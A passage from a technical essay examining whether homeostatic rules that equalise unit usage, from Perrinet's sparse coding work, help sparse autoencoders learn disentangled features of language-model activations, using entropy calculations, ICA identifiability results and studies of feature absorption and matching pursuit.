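This would be a reasonable measure for a neuron that could detect only the order of spikes, which is the case Perrinet had in mind. It has little bearing on a sparse autoencoder, where a researcher can read every unit's activity exactly.

The 2019 results raise a similar problem. Histogram equalisation does best on curves of a total cost $F$, and their caption refers to the version of the cost that includes $\mu W$, the term for differences between the units' distributions of coefficients. Every patch had 21 active units, so any gap between the rules must come from the reconstruction error or from $W$. Perrinet describes the faster fall in $F$ as a faster fall in representation error, but the curves show only the total. If accuracy varied little, $W$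 probably accounts for much of the gap, and histogram equalisation is the rule designed to bring $W$ to zero. SparseNet's variance rule finished near the control according to one caption, although the text elsewhere ranks it higher.

A dictionary with a lower $W$ is not necessarily better. In the experiment by Chanin and colleagues with one common and three rare features, the correct dictionary has one unit per feature, with firing frequencies of 25%, 5%, 5% and 5%. If every active coefficient is 1, $W$ is the sum of the units' distances from the average frequency, or 0.15 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.30. Absorption lowers the common unit's frequency to 20% and $W$ to about 0.23, so the dictionary with absorption scores better on this term than the correct one.

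### Were the textural filters noise?

Perrinet asked in 2010 whether the textural filters were inefficient and captured noise, or whether they corresponded to independent features of natural images. The paper offers some reasons to suspect noise. The filters resemble those produced by principal component analysis, which are suited to coding arbitrary patches, including random ones. Their matches also tended to be weaker when they were selected.

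In the computational notebook *Extending Olshausens classical SparseNet*, Perrinet (2017) sorted a dictionary's units by the variance of their coefficients. The units with high variance seemed to have learned more. Those with low variance looked like textures closer to the dictionary's initial state, so they may simply not have finished learning. A companion notebook, *Reproducing Olshausen's classical SparseNet (part 3)* (Perrinet, 2017), tried seven learning rates spanning a factor of 100. Without homeostasis, learning did not fully converge at any of them.

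But texture-like filters can be useful. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland found that dictionaries with many more units than dimensions develop new kinds of filter, including blobs, ridges and gratings (patterns of repeated stripes). In *Highly overcomplete sparse coding* (2013), Olshausen saw new types appear as the ratio of units to dimensions approached ten. These dictionaries could describe images to the same accuracy with a smaller sum of coefficients, and they were modestly better at removing noise. Perrinet's 2010 dictionary had only 324 units for 256 pixels, so these results don't show that its textural filters were useful, but they are a reason not to dismiss a filter just because it looks like a texture.

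The filters' disappearance under homeostasis also doesn't show that they were only half-trained. Selection by rank gives a weakly matching filter more chances to win, and each win changes the filter. In Perrinet's account, this continues until all the filters are similarly selective. The process would turn a half-trained filter into an edge, but it might do the same to a filter that had correctly captured some diffuse property of the images.

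Answering the question would require a ground truth, a list of the components that actually make up the images, and photographs do not come with one. The model assumes that some dictionary $\Phi$ generated each patch, but nobody knows what $\Phi$ is or whether there is only one. Low error does not identify $\Phi$ either. In very long training runs, Perrinet saw edges drift slowly from one orientation to another while overall efficiency stayed the same, which means that many different dictionaries were about equally good.

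The 2019 paper instead justifies the more uniform filters by their closer resemblance to the visual cortex. This resemblance is relevant to a model of the brain, but it does not show whether a filter represents one component of the image, and cortical cells themselves vary in shape.

Artificial images do have known components. Gerhard, Savin and Triesch (2009), in *A robust biologically plausible implementation of ICA-like learning*, trained a network with homeostasis to solve the bars problem, in which each image is a set of overlapping horizontal and vertical bars. But the network also had adaptive inhibition between units, so the result does not show that homeostasis alone is enough. The bars in the standard version of the task are also equally common and independent of one another, like the components in Olshausen and Field's simplest artificial images. A more useful test for the textural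 filters would train networks with and without the homeostatic rule on images that combine common edges with rarer textures in known proportions.

### A test with labelled images

Object labels allow a less direct check of the features. In *A homeostatic gain control mechanism to improve event-driven object recognition*, Grimaldi, Boutin and colleagues added a frequency-based gain to a network with input from an event camera, which reports brightness changes at individual pixels. The network learned its features without labels, and a simple classifier then tried to recognise each object from how often the units had fired.

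On a set of playing-card symbols, accuracy rose from 95% to 100%. The available test set has 20 samples, so five percentage points amount to one card, but the accuracy was averaged over 100 training runs, and the results also became more stable. Besides adding the homeostatic gain, the new network started from random values and trained all its layers together, whereas the original started its units from the first inputs it received and trained one layer at a time. On N-MNIST, a much larger set of handwritten digits, the new network did not improve accuracy significantly.

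The gain had a clearer effect in keeping units learning. When Grimaldi and colleagues started the original method from random values, only a few units developed any structure. Homeostasis balanced the use of units across each layer, and the units learned more general patterns. The experiment is therefore good evidence that balancing keeps units alive, but much weaker evidence that it makes the features more useful. Classification accuracy is also a poor measure of disentanglement, because a classifier can combine several units that each respond to a mixture of features.

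### Switching the rule off

In 2010 Perrinet found that the homeostatic functions matter only while the dictionary is being learned, because they have converged by the end of training. The gain used by Grimaldi and colleagues likewise returns to 1 once all units fire equally often. Homeostasis in these models therefore aids training, and any benefit it brings must be present in the finished dictionary.

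This works because units that represent edges at different positions and orientations can become about equally selective. It would work less well for the four features in Chanin and colleagues' experiment. If each unit responded only to its own feature, the average firing frequency would be 10%, and Perrinet's 2019 formula would give the common unit a gain of 0.60 and the rare ones a gain of 1.30. The gains would never return to 1, so the rule would favour the rare units for as long as it was on, and switching it off could change which units fire.

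## Whether equal use makes features independent

Perrinet concluded in 2010 that fair competition between units finds independent components more efficiently. Photographs could not settle whether he was right, but his reasoning can be checked, and it conflates four properties that one might expect a good code to have.

### Four properties of a code

Equal use and sparsity concern how often units fire, statistical independence concerns whether their activities depend on one another, and disentanglement concerns how the units match the features. Each code in the table has only one of these four properties.

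| Only property | Features in the data | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Equal use | Two independent features, each in half of the inputs | Two identical units, both firing when either feature is present (75%) |
| Sparsity | Two independent features, each in 2% of inputs | One unit for either feature (4%), one for both together (0.04%), the rest dead |
| Independence | Five independent features, each in half of the inputs | One unit for either of two features (75%), one for any of the other three (88%) |
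| Disentanglement | "Latin alphabet" in 90% of texts, "English" in 60% | One unit for each feature |

*Sparse Filtering*, by Ngiam, Koh and colleagues, also separates sparsity from balance. Their algorithm represents each example with only a few active units and gives every unit the same average squared activity, which they call high dispersal. They don't consider high dispersal strictly necessary for good features, but they found that enforcing it kept the same units from always being active.

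Sparsity and independence are also easy to confuse. In *Sparsity vs. Statistical Independence in Adaptive Signal Representations*, Bénichou and Saito take two independent numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1 and rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The new coordinates cluster more closely around zero, so they are sparser, but they depend on each other. In a second example, a single spike appears at a random position in a list of $n$ entries. With one unit per position, the code is sparse and disentangled, and its units are used equally. But the units are strongly dependent, because when one is active, all the others are inactive.

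A rotation can also make units equally used when the features themselves occur at different frequencies. Suppose that two features of varying strength lie along perpendicular directions, one present in 20% of inputs and the other, independently, in 2%. A dictionary with one unit per feature has firing frequencies of 20% and 2%. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives each feature a component along both new directions. If coefficients can be negative, as in sparse coding, both units then fire whenever either feature is present, on 21.6% of inputs. The reconstruction is still perfect and the units are used equally, but each unit mixes the two features.

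L0 has nearly doubled, from 0.22 to 0.43, so a sparsity penalty would favour the original dictionary, while a rule based only on balance would favour the rotated one.

### Perrinet's argument

The case for equal use in the 2010 paper comes down to three premises:

1. Without regulation, units that learn early keep winning, and late learners never develop.
2. If every unit costs the same number of bits to name, a code is most efficient when all units are equally likely to be selected.
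3. An efficient code recovers the independent causes of the data.

There is good evidence for the problem of late learners. In 2019 Perrinet tried several ways of finding the coefficients, including two that use an L1 penalty, and some units could learn faster than others with all of them. Sparsity offers no protection, since a code can be sparse simply because most of its units are dead, as Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) point out in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*

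However, Perrinet noted in 2010 that a unit learns slowly once it has settled on a component, because little error remains to learn from. The more serious objection is that late learners need only a minimum amount of use. A unit that fires on 0.1% of inputs still gets 1,000 chances to learn from a million inputs. This premise therefore supports a lower limit on firing frequency, which is a much weaker requirement than equal use.

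Using units equally often is efficient if activating a unit takes the same resources however common that unit is. This assumption is reasonable for neurons, since a spike takes no less energy when its neuron fires often. But the advantage of equal use disappears if common units can have shorter codes, as common letters do in Morse code. Selecting units at random would also make them all equally likely, but the selection would describe nothing about the image. The selected units need to describe the input well, and a dictionary with uneven use may need fewer of them to do so.

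Perrinet argued that making a representation as efficient as possible also makes its features as independent as possible. The rotated dictionary gives this some support, because mixing two rarely active features made the code less sparse, but only for data that really do consist of independent, rarely active causes. For the single-spike data, Bénichou and Saito proved that no invertible linear transformation gives independent coordinates when there are more than two positions. They also found that some of the transformations that come closest to independence make every coordinate active on every input.

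Edge-shaped filters learned from images are poor evidence that balancing has uncovered independent causes, because they have a simpler explanation. In *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, Brito and Gerstner (2016) show that sparse coding and methods that search for independent components use essentially the same learning rule, in which each connection changes in proportion to its input times a nonlinear function of the unit's response. They tried ten such functions on patches of natural images, and seven produced localised, oriented filters. The rule works even for a single unit, for which equal use has no meaning.

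### What equal use does to dependence

The link between efficient codes and independence is older than these models. Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (*Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, 1989) wanted independent units because they make coincidences easy to judge. To learn whether a combination of events predicts a reward, an animal must first know how often the combination occurs. If the units are independent, it can work this out from how often each one is active.

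Their route to such a code runs in the opposite direction from equal use. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ fires and 0 if it does not. Its entropy, the average information in bits from learning its state, is

$$h(p_i) = -p_i \log_2 p_i - (1-p_i)\log_2(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is its firing frequency. The joint entropy $H(Y)$ is the information from learning the states of all $M$ units together. The dependence between them is the difference:

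$$C(Y) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} h(p_i) - H(Y)$$

Painsky, Rosset and Feder (2015), in *Generalized Independent Component Analysis Over Finite Alphabets*, describe $C$ as the extra code length that results from coding each unit separately, as if the units were independent. $C$ is never negative, and it is zero only when the units are independent. If the code loses no information, the data determine the joint entropy $H(Y)$, so lowering $C$ means lowering the sum of the units' separate entropies. This is why Barlow and colleagues looked for a code of minimum entropy.

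For a fixed total activity, the sum of the units' entropies is largest when all units fire equally often. The function $h$ rises steeply near zero and flattens towards one half, so a rare unit gains more entropy from firing slightly more often than a common unit loses from firing slightly less often. For example, if one unit's frequency drops from 24% to 23% and another's rises from 4% to 5%, the sum grows by 0.027 bits.

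Among codes that lose no information and have the same L0, a code that uses its units equally therefore has the greatest dependence between them. Perrinet calls equal probabilities the maximum-entropy solution, but this refers to entropy calculated from the units' separate probabilities. The joint entropy can't exceed the sum of the separate entropies, so equal use raises the limit on how much information the units could carry together. They reach that limit only if they are also independent, and equal use doesn't by itself make them independent.

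### Four features and four units

If one of four independent features is present in 24% of inputs and the other three in 4% each, the common feature has an entropy of 0.80 bits and each rare one has 0.24, for a total of 1.52 bits. A dictionary with one unit per feature has an L0 of 0.36, and its units are independent.

Now require each of the four units to fire on 9% of inputs, which keeps L0 at 0.36. Their separate entropies are 0.44 bits each, or 1.75 in total. If the units' states depend only on the four features, together they can't convey more than the 1.52 bits that the features contain. The dependence must therefore be at least

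$$1.75 - 1.52 \approx 0.22 \text{ bits},$$

using unrounded values.

The actual figure is higher, because no such code can preserve all the information. The common feature occurs without any of the others on $0.24 \times 0.96^3$, or 21%, of inputs. These inputs are identical, so a unit must fire on all of them or none, and a unit limited to 9% of inputs cannot fire on any. All four units are therefore silent, as they are when no feature is present. Because the code cannot distinguish these two cases, it can convey at most 0.82 bits, and the dependence is at least 0.93 bits.

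To represent the common feature at all, the units have to divide it up by some further property of the input. Suppose that the common feature is a horizontal edge in an image patch and the rare ones are red, green and blue spots. The edge is near the top in 9% of patches, in the middle in 9% and near the bottom in 6%. The units could then divide the work like this:

| Unit | Fires on | Firing frequency |
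|---|---|---|
| 1 | an edge near the top | 9.0% |
| 2 | an edge in the middle | 9.0% |
| 3 | an edge near the bottom or a blue spot | 9.8% |
| 4 | a red spot or a green spot | 7.8% |

The common feature is split among three units, and one unit merges two rare features. Unit 3 combines a remnant of the edge with the remaining spot. The units are used nearly equally, and L0 is still 0.36.

The dependence between these units is only about 0.02 bits because the position of the edge adds information, so the code can convey 1.71 bits instead of 1.52. The minimum of 0.22 bits applies only to units that respond to nothing except the four features. Natural images and text have many other properties that could be used to divide a common feature, so equal use need not make the units strongly dependent. In this example, equal use harms disentanglement because nobody could tell from unit 4 whether a spot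 was red or green, but a measure of independence would hardly detect this.

A real learning algorithm also has to keep the reconstruction error low, which discourages merging red with green. A weak homeostatic rule might leave the frequencies uneven instead of causing that merger.

The number of units also matters. With nine units and the same L0, six could divide the edge by position and three could each respond to one colour of spot, with every unit firing on 4% of inputs. This would still split the edge, but it would not merge any features. A large dictionary can therefore reach equal use mainly through feature splitting, which does less harm than merging. Barlow and colleagues proved that extra capacity can, in some cases, lower the entropy of a code.

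The calculation also assumes that the units are noiseless, that only their on/off states matter and that total activity stays the same. A unit that fired at random on half of the edges would add to the joint entropy without conveying anything about the image. Graded activities can carry information that the on/off states leave out. If total activity could fall, equal use might not raise the sum of the entropies, but the units could then convey less.

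The conflict disappears when the features are equally common. If each of the four occurs in 9% of inputs, one unit per feature gives equal use with no dependence. The conflict is slight when the frequencies differ only a little. With frequencies of 12%, 8%, 8% and 8%, the minimum dependence falls from 0.22 bits to 0.01 bits. The edges in Perrinet's photographs may be nearly equal in frequency, but features of language differ far more.

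Even when features are equally common, a dictionary whose units are used equally often may not be the right one. In the earlier example of two perpendicular features, if each feature were present in 10% of inputs, the correct units would fire on 10% each and the rotated ones on 19% each, so both dictionaries would be balanced.

### What independent component analysis requires

Perrinet related the goal of homeostatic learning to independent component analysis (ICA) and suggested that the algorithm might separate mixed signals. ICA starts from measurements $x = As$, where $s$ is a list of unknown sources and $A$ is an unknown matrix that mixes them. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews when the data determine $A$. In the basic version, there are as many sources as measurements, $A$ is invertible, and the sources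 are independent and non-Gaussian (their values do not follow a bell curve). The data then determine the sources, apart from their order and scale.

Independence alone is not always enough to identify the original sources. Two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are still independent and equally active, but each is an even mixture of both sources. No amount of data can show which axes correspond to the sources. Non-Gaussian sources form a cloud that is not rotationally symmetric. A sum of independent sources is generally closer to Gaussian than the sources themselves, so ICA can look for the directions along which the data are least Gaussian.

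ICA does not require sources to be active equally often. It usually sets every source's variance to one, but this only fixes the scale. Sources that are active on 20% and 2% of inputs can both have a variance of one.

For on/off sources, unequal frequencies are no obstacle either. Painsky and colleagues give a method that recovers the frequencies of independent sources from the probabilities of the patterns they produce. In the example of four features, the rarest pattern has all four present, with probability $p_1 = 0.24 \times 0.04^3$. The next rarest lacks only the common feature, so its probability is $p_2 = 0.76 \times 0.04^3$. Then

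$$\frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_2} = 0.24,$$

which is the common feature's frequency. The third-rarest pattern gives 0.04 in the same way. The method needs accurate probabilities for every pattern, so it is not practical for large dictionaries, but it shows that the information is there without any balancing.

Low entropy can identify sources because mixing raises entropy. If two independent on/off sources are combined into a unit that fires when exactly one of them is present, that unit has a higher entropy than either source. *Linear Independent Component Analysis over Finite Fields* (Painsky, Rosset and Feder, 2018) describes how Arie Yeredor used this property to separate mixed sources by minimising entropy. If two independent features each fire on 4% of inputs, the mixed unit fires on 7.7%. Minimising entropy would select the pure units, while a rule with a target firing rate of 9% would favour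 the mixed one.

The guarantees become weaker when the mixing is nonlinear. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that independent samples then no longer determine the sources, even non-Gaussian ones, and that extra information is needed, such as the order of events in time. Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result for disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). They showed that learning from unlabelled data can't guarantee a disentangled result for arbitrary models with independent causes. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that the same data, even an infinite amount, fit a second model, and a representation that is disentangled for one model is entangled for the other.

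These results do not rule out success with sparse autoencoders, which are based on the assumptions that features add up linearly and that few are active at once. These assumptions can make one solution preferable to the rest, and if they match how the language model represents its features, that solution may be the right one. But the basic ICA theorem requires an invertible matrix, so it does not apply directly to a sparse autoencoder, which normally has many more units than input dimensions.

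### When the features are correlated

A disentangled code should reproduce the correlations between features, although the discussion so far has treated independence as desirable. Painsky and colleagues warn that sources are usually not fully independent in practice. This is clearly true of features of text, since a text that mentions a goalkeeper is more likely than most to mention a penalty.

Hidden variables can sometimes be recovered even if they are not independent. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) study data that hidden variables generate through an unknown, possibly nonlinear function. Their conditions for recovery concern which hidden variables affect which measurements. For example, given two groups of measurements, one can separate the hidden variables that affect both groups from those that affect only one. If the pattern of influences is varied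 enough, every hidden variable can be recovered. Their method encourages each measurement to depend on few hidden variables and does not consider how often each variable is active.

When features are correlated, reducing dependence between units can do harm. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment, two features led to absorption: a common one present in 25% of inputs and a rare one present in 5%, always alongside the common one. Two units that match these features have entropies of 0.81 and 0.29 bits and a joint entropy of 0.99 bits, so their dependence is 0.11 bits. After absorption, the joint entropy is still 0.99 bits, because the features present can still be determined from the units' states. But the common feature's unit now fires on only 20% of inputs, so its entropy falls to 0.72 bits and the dependence falls to 0.02 bits.

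The code with absorption is more independent by this measure than the correct code, and it is also sparser and more evenly used. The correct code has the same 0.11 bits of dependence as the features themselves, a figure known here only because Chanin and colleagues built the data.

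## What changes when the data come from a language model

Perrinet developed homeostatic rules for photographs, where most units learn edges. Four things change when the input is a language model's activations: how widely features differ in frequency, what the units must match, how they compete, and who decides the number of units.

### Common and rare features

Image patches come from random places in a photograph, so an edge is about as common near the top of a patch as near the bottom. Edges at some angles are more common than others, but none is thousands of times rarer than the rest. Word frequencies vary much more, and some words are thousands of times rarer than others. In natural language, these frequencies approximately follow Zipf's law, under which the $r$-th most common word occurs about $1/r$ as often as the most common one.

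In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in sparse autoencoders trained on retrievers, which are language models that match search queries with documents. Their TopK autoencoders had 32,768 units, 16 of them active on each token. Across a large text collection, the units' frequencies were roughly Zipfian, although a few units fired extremely often and the rest of the curve fell less steeply than it does for words. Token-level frequencies can't fit Zipf's law exactly, because they have to add up to 16, and under a strict $1/r$ law the most common unit would then have to fire on about 146% of tokens.

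By the researchers' labelling, most units responded to a broad topic such as archaeology, a tenth to a narrow concept such as buying, and only about a third to a particular word. Their unequal frequencies were also useful. Clavié and colleagues used the units as search terms in BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents that gives more weight to terms found in fewer documents. With one retriever, this raised the average score on 15 test sets from 0.415 to 0.474. If every unit occurred in the same number of documents, this weighting would not distinguish between them.

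Units that rarely fire can be very interpretable. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports how often units fired on 500,000 samples from a medical model, and finds no correlation between a unit's firing frequency and its interpretability. A very small number of units fired on almost all samples. One of the most interpretable units, which responded to a raised hemidiaphragm (half of the muscle below the lungs), fired on only 159 (0.03%).

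With such a distribution, equal use would cause both splitting and merging on a large scale. Suppose there are 10,000 features, the feature at rank $r$ is present on $1/r$ of tokens, and the dictionary has one unit per feature. L0 is then about 9.8. To keep L0 the same under equal use, every unit must fire on 0.098% of tokens, which is the frequency of the feature at rank 1,022. More common features are present too often for one unit to cover. If exactly one unit fires for each feature present, the 1,022 most common features take up about 7,700 units, and the other 9,000 or so, which are too rare to fill a unit each, share the remaining 2,300 at nearly four features to a unit.

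Minimising the training loss leads to a very different allocation. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models features that are either present or absent. A feature with frequency $p_i$ adds $p_i$ to the average loss if it has no unit and $\lambda p_i$ if it has one, where $\lambda$ is the sparsity penalty. Giving it a unit therefore lowers the loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$. The loss is lowest when each of the $N$ most common features has one of the $N$ units, so the units are used as unequally as those features occur.

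The allocation of units to features can go wrong when a feature varies continuously. Michaud and colleagues trained small ReLU autoencoders on points around a circle and found that dozens of units could divide the circle into shorter and shorter arcs, with each added unit slightly lowering the loss. In a simulation with 100 million units, one common feature of this kind took up so many units that the dictionary covered only 3 million features. They do not know whether this happens in real networks. When the artificial points also varied in their distance from the centre, adding units soon stopped lowering the loss. Balancing units toward equal use would encourage the division even if it did not lower the loss. If each unit's target is to be active on 0.1% of tokens, a circular feature present on 10% of tokens meets that target only if about 100 units share it.

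Unequal frequencies also worsen the problem of late learners. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that under ordinary gradient descent, the average update to a feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. With 16,384 units and frequencies that follow $1/r$, the slowest direction takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn as the fastest. With Adam, the optimiser that many sparse autoencoders use, the paper's analysis still gives a ratio of at least 128.

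Vafaii and colleagues' own method, BeFOND, corrects the updates for how often units are active, individually and together. Under the assumptions of their theorem, the model then learns every direction at the same rate. This helps with features that are learned late, without requiring rare features to fire more often. BeFOND also has a "homeostatic leak", which pulls each unit's activity back towards an expected level. The model learns that level from the unit's average activity, so each unit has its own set level, as living neurons do.

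### What the units have to match

In the sparse coding model of the visual cortex, the units are the representation being learned. A sparse autoencoder is instead trained on the activations of a network that has already learned to predict text. Suppose this network represents "written in French" on 2% of tokens. If a homeostatic rule holds the corresponding unit to 0.5%, the unit does not fire on three-quarters of those tokens, and anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that the network does not represent French there. The correct firing frequency depends on the language model and the text, but a target derived only from L0 and the number of units is set without regard to either.

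Good reconstruction does not guarantee a match either. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited units and only one active per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the whole space with closely spaced directions. It could also use its units equally by placing more of them where inputs are common. Such an autoencoder would be accurate, balanced and as sparse as possible, but it would reveal nothing about how the network organises its activity.

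A more direct test is to put the reconstruction back into the language model and measure how much its predictions worsen. On a scale where deleting the activations scores zero, an autoencoder with 16 million units scored 98.2% on GPT-4. Yet the predictions were only as good as Gao et al. would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. He et al. likewise found that raising L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on the share of variance their autoencoders reconstructed, but generally improved the language model's predictions. The information missing from a reconstruction can therefore matter for predictions even when the reconstruction error is small. If a homeostatic rule reduces a common unit's activity, the effect on predictions could be larger than the reconstruction error suggests.

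Even this test checks only the sum of the units' contributions, so the rotated dictionary from the earlier two-feature example would pass it perfectly, although each of its units mixes both features.

### One-pass encoders

Matching pursuit compares each unit with the part of the input that earlier selections left unexplained, whereas a one-pass encoder computes every pre-activation from the original input. In the earlier example with matches of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30, matching pursuit skipped the second unit because it nearly duplicated the first. A TopK encoder with the same directions and $k = 2$ would select both units. Training can reduce this redundancy to a limited extent by making the encoder's weights differ from the dictionary.

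Vafaii and colleagues prove one such limit for ReLU and JumpReLU units, which base their activity on a single weighted sum of the input. If a feature's direction partly overlaps with another's, then in general no function of that sum can give the exact probability that the feature is present. This is because how much one observation should count depends on the others. For example, wet grass may be due to rain or a sprinkler, but if the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less so, even though the grass is just as wet. The proof does not cover TopK, because whether a TopK unit fires depends on all the other pre-activations.

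The encoder also determines whether a homeostatic gain has any effect. Suppose that a rule multiplies unit $i$'s pre-activation $z_i$ by a gain $\gamma_i$:

| Design | Immediate effect of the gain | How training can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | The unit fires on the same inputs, at a different strength | The decoder changes the length of the unit's direction |
| JumpReLU | The unit fires on more or fewer inputs | The threshold changes in proportion to the gain, and the decoder changes the direction's length |
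| TopK, where the gain also scales the coefficient | Different units win | The encoder's weights change in inverse proportion to the gain |
| TopK, where the gain affects only selection and all directions have length one | Different units win | No free correction: rescaling the encoder gives coefficients of the wrong size |

With ReLU, a gain of 1.3 turns a pre-activation of 0.50 into 0.65 and one of −0.20 into −0.26. The unit fires in the first case and not in the second, just as it would without the gain. With JumpReLU and a threshold of 0.60, the same gain makes the unit fire at 0.50, which it otherwise would not. Training can cancel this by raising the threshold to 0.78. The last row of the table is closest to Perrinet's design. With matching pursuit, training has even fewer ways to undo the gain, because there are no separate encoder weights.

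A rule like Földiák's, which adjusts the threshold itself, is harder for training to cancel. If the rule alone controls the threshold, it can make up for any change in the scale of the encoder's weights. If training also adjusts the threshold to lower the loss, the threshold will generally settle between the value the rule would produce and the value training would produce.

Balancing is also likely to harm reconstruction more in a one-pass encoder than in matching pursuit. If a homeostatic rule keeps matching pursuit from selecting a unit, the part of the input that the unit would have explained stays in the residual, and the next selection can pick it up. With ReLU or JumpReLU, silencing one unit leaves all the other pre-activations unchanged, so the feature goes missing from the reconstruction until training adapts, unless another unit was already firing for it. TopK replaces the silenced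 unit with the one that has the next-largest pre-activation, whether or not that unit explains what is missing.

### Autoencoders that use matching pursuit

Several recent sparse autoencoders replace the one-pass encoder with matching pursuit. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) trained one with 1,000 units on images of handwritten digits, with ten selections per image. Its units fired about equally often without any homeostatic rule. The units of a ReLU autoencoder did too, while JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders used their units very unevenly.

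Although both dictionaries were balanced, the most frequently used units looked like whole digits in the ReLU dictionary and like pen strokes in the matching pursuit dictionary. The matching pursuit dictionary also contained digit-like units, which tended to have larger coefficients and to fire somewhat less often. Equal use therefore did not determine what the units represented. The result also shows that matching pursuit does not always need a homeostatic rule to use its units evenly, although Perrinet had found it unstable without one. Handwritten digits are an easy test of even use, since the ten digits are about equally common.

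*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a companion paper from the same group, suggested that matching pursuit might also separate features better. On artificial data with 20 concepts, some subtypes of others, a ReLU autoencoder showed feature absorption, while the matching pursuit version recovered the hierarchy.

The advantage did not carry over to a language model. In *Training matching pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, David Chanin (2025) trained matching pursuit autoencoders with about 32,000 units on Gemma 2 2B. None had dead units, even without a loss term to prevent them, and they reconstructed the activations better than one-pass autoencoders with the same L0. But simple classifiers detected concepts less well from one or 16 of their units, and they showed more absorption. Each selection also took as much computation as a full pass through an ordinary encoder, so the main runs took about a day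 instead of about two hours.

Chanin's explanation is that absorption can improve reconstruction without raising L0, so an encoder that reconstructs better may also absorb more. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found further evidence on artificial data with 16,384 known features, whose frequencies ranged from 40% to 0.05%. They represented these features in fewer and fewer dimensions, which made the directions overlap more. The one-pass autoencoders then reconstructed the data less well. Matching pursuit reconstructed it better, but its units matched the true features less well. It apparently used accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error.

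These experiments show that the three claims about balancing need not all be true together, although Chanin did not measure how evenly the units fired on language. A dictionary can have no dead units and reconstruct accurately with few active units, yet still represent individual features worse than competing dictionaries.

Selecting units in several steps may not be the cause of the poor features. BeFOND also updates its units' activities repeatedly, with overlapping units inhibiting one another. On artificial data from the same benchmark, it matched the true features better than the one-pass autoencoders at every level of overlap. Removing the interactions between units made the match worse, especially when overlap was high. But another iterative method in the same study, with a dictionary trained by Adam, did worse than the one-pass autoencoders on Gemma. The way the dictionary is trained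 seems to matter at least as much as the competition between units.

### Width is a choice

A cortex has a fixed number of cells, so a cell that never responds is wasted. In a sparse autoencoder, the experimenter chooses the number of units, and that choice changes how often each unit must fire for all of them to be used equally. In the dictionaries that He and colleagues trained to an L0 of 80, each unit would have to fire about 0.5% of the time with 16,000 units but only 0.12% with 65,000, even though French text, for example, is equally common in the data either way.

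A dead unit also doesn't prove that a code is bad, because deleting a unit that never fires changes neither the reconstructions nor the other units. Perrinet's 2019 cost function would still penalize the dictionary for it. A dead unit does waste computation, since the encoder calculates its pre-activation on every token. The waste can be considerable. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million units were alive.

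Unused units matter more when important features remain to be learned. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing dictionaries of 4,096 units on their 16,384 features, because they believe that autoencoders for language models are always too small to cover every feature. In that case, each dead unit leaves one more feature without a unit, and the shortage makes the remaining units more likely to mix features. Reviving the unit could help, but the training loss does not push it to fire as often as the others.

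Adding units does not automatically help either. Gao and colleagues found that on GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed grows roughly as the number of units to the power 0.65. Four times as many units need about 2.5 times as many tokens, so at the same L0 the average unit fires only about 60% as many times during training. Units in a larger dictionary therefore have fewer examples to learn from, and a method that learns well from rare examples should benefit more from the added units. Vafaii and colleagues' results on Gemma fit this expectation. They scored how well researchers could change one attribute that the model represents without disturbing others. As the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 524,000 units, BeFOND's score rose from 0.786 to 0.827. The best one-pass autoencoder trained on the same amount of text reached 0.748 at the largest size.

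Some methods adjust the dictionary's width during training. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* grows a dictionary by adding an activation vector whenever matching pursuit reconstructs it too poorly from the existing entries. This takes about 1% of the training time of a sparse autoencoder, which made it practical for a language model with 405 billion parameters. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) keeps unused units in reserve. When the reconstruction leaves out a useful direction, the method first checks whether an existing unit can represent it. If none can, it assigns the direction to an unused unit, with a threshold set to give the required sparsity.

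## Penalties on how often units fire

Quotas and gains directly alter which units are chosen. A gentler method adds a penalty to the training loss when units fire at undesirable frequencies. Gradient descent minimizes the sum of the penalty and the reconstruction error, so a unit can keep an undesirable frequency if doing so reduces the error by more than the penalty.

### A target for average activity

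Early sparse autoencoders already had a term of this kind. In the version from Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes, *Sparse autoencoder*, each unit's activity lies between 0 and 1. Let $\hat\rho_i$ be the average activity of unit $i$ over the training data and $\rho$ the target, often 0.05. The penalty is

$$\beta\sum_i\left[\rho\ln\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho_i}+(1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho_i}\right],$$

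where $\beta$ sets its weight. The expression in brackets is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability $\rho$ and one with probability $\hat\rho_i$. It is zero when the two match.

The penalty rises faster below the target than above it. With a target of 0.05, the penalty is 0.011 for an average of 0.09 and 0.041 for an average of 0.01, although both are 0.04 from the target. It grows without limit as the average approaches zero. The penalty therefore acts against units that stop firing as well as units that fire too often.

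Because every unit has the same $\rho$, the penalty equalises average activity, but this does not guarantee equal use. A unit that is fully active on 5% of inputs and silent on the rest has an average activity of 0.05, as does a unit that stays at 0.05 on every input and carries no information. SparseNet's variance rule had a similar limitation.

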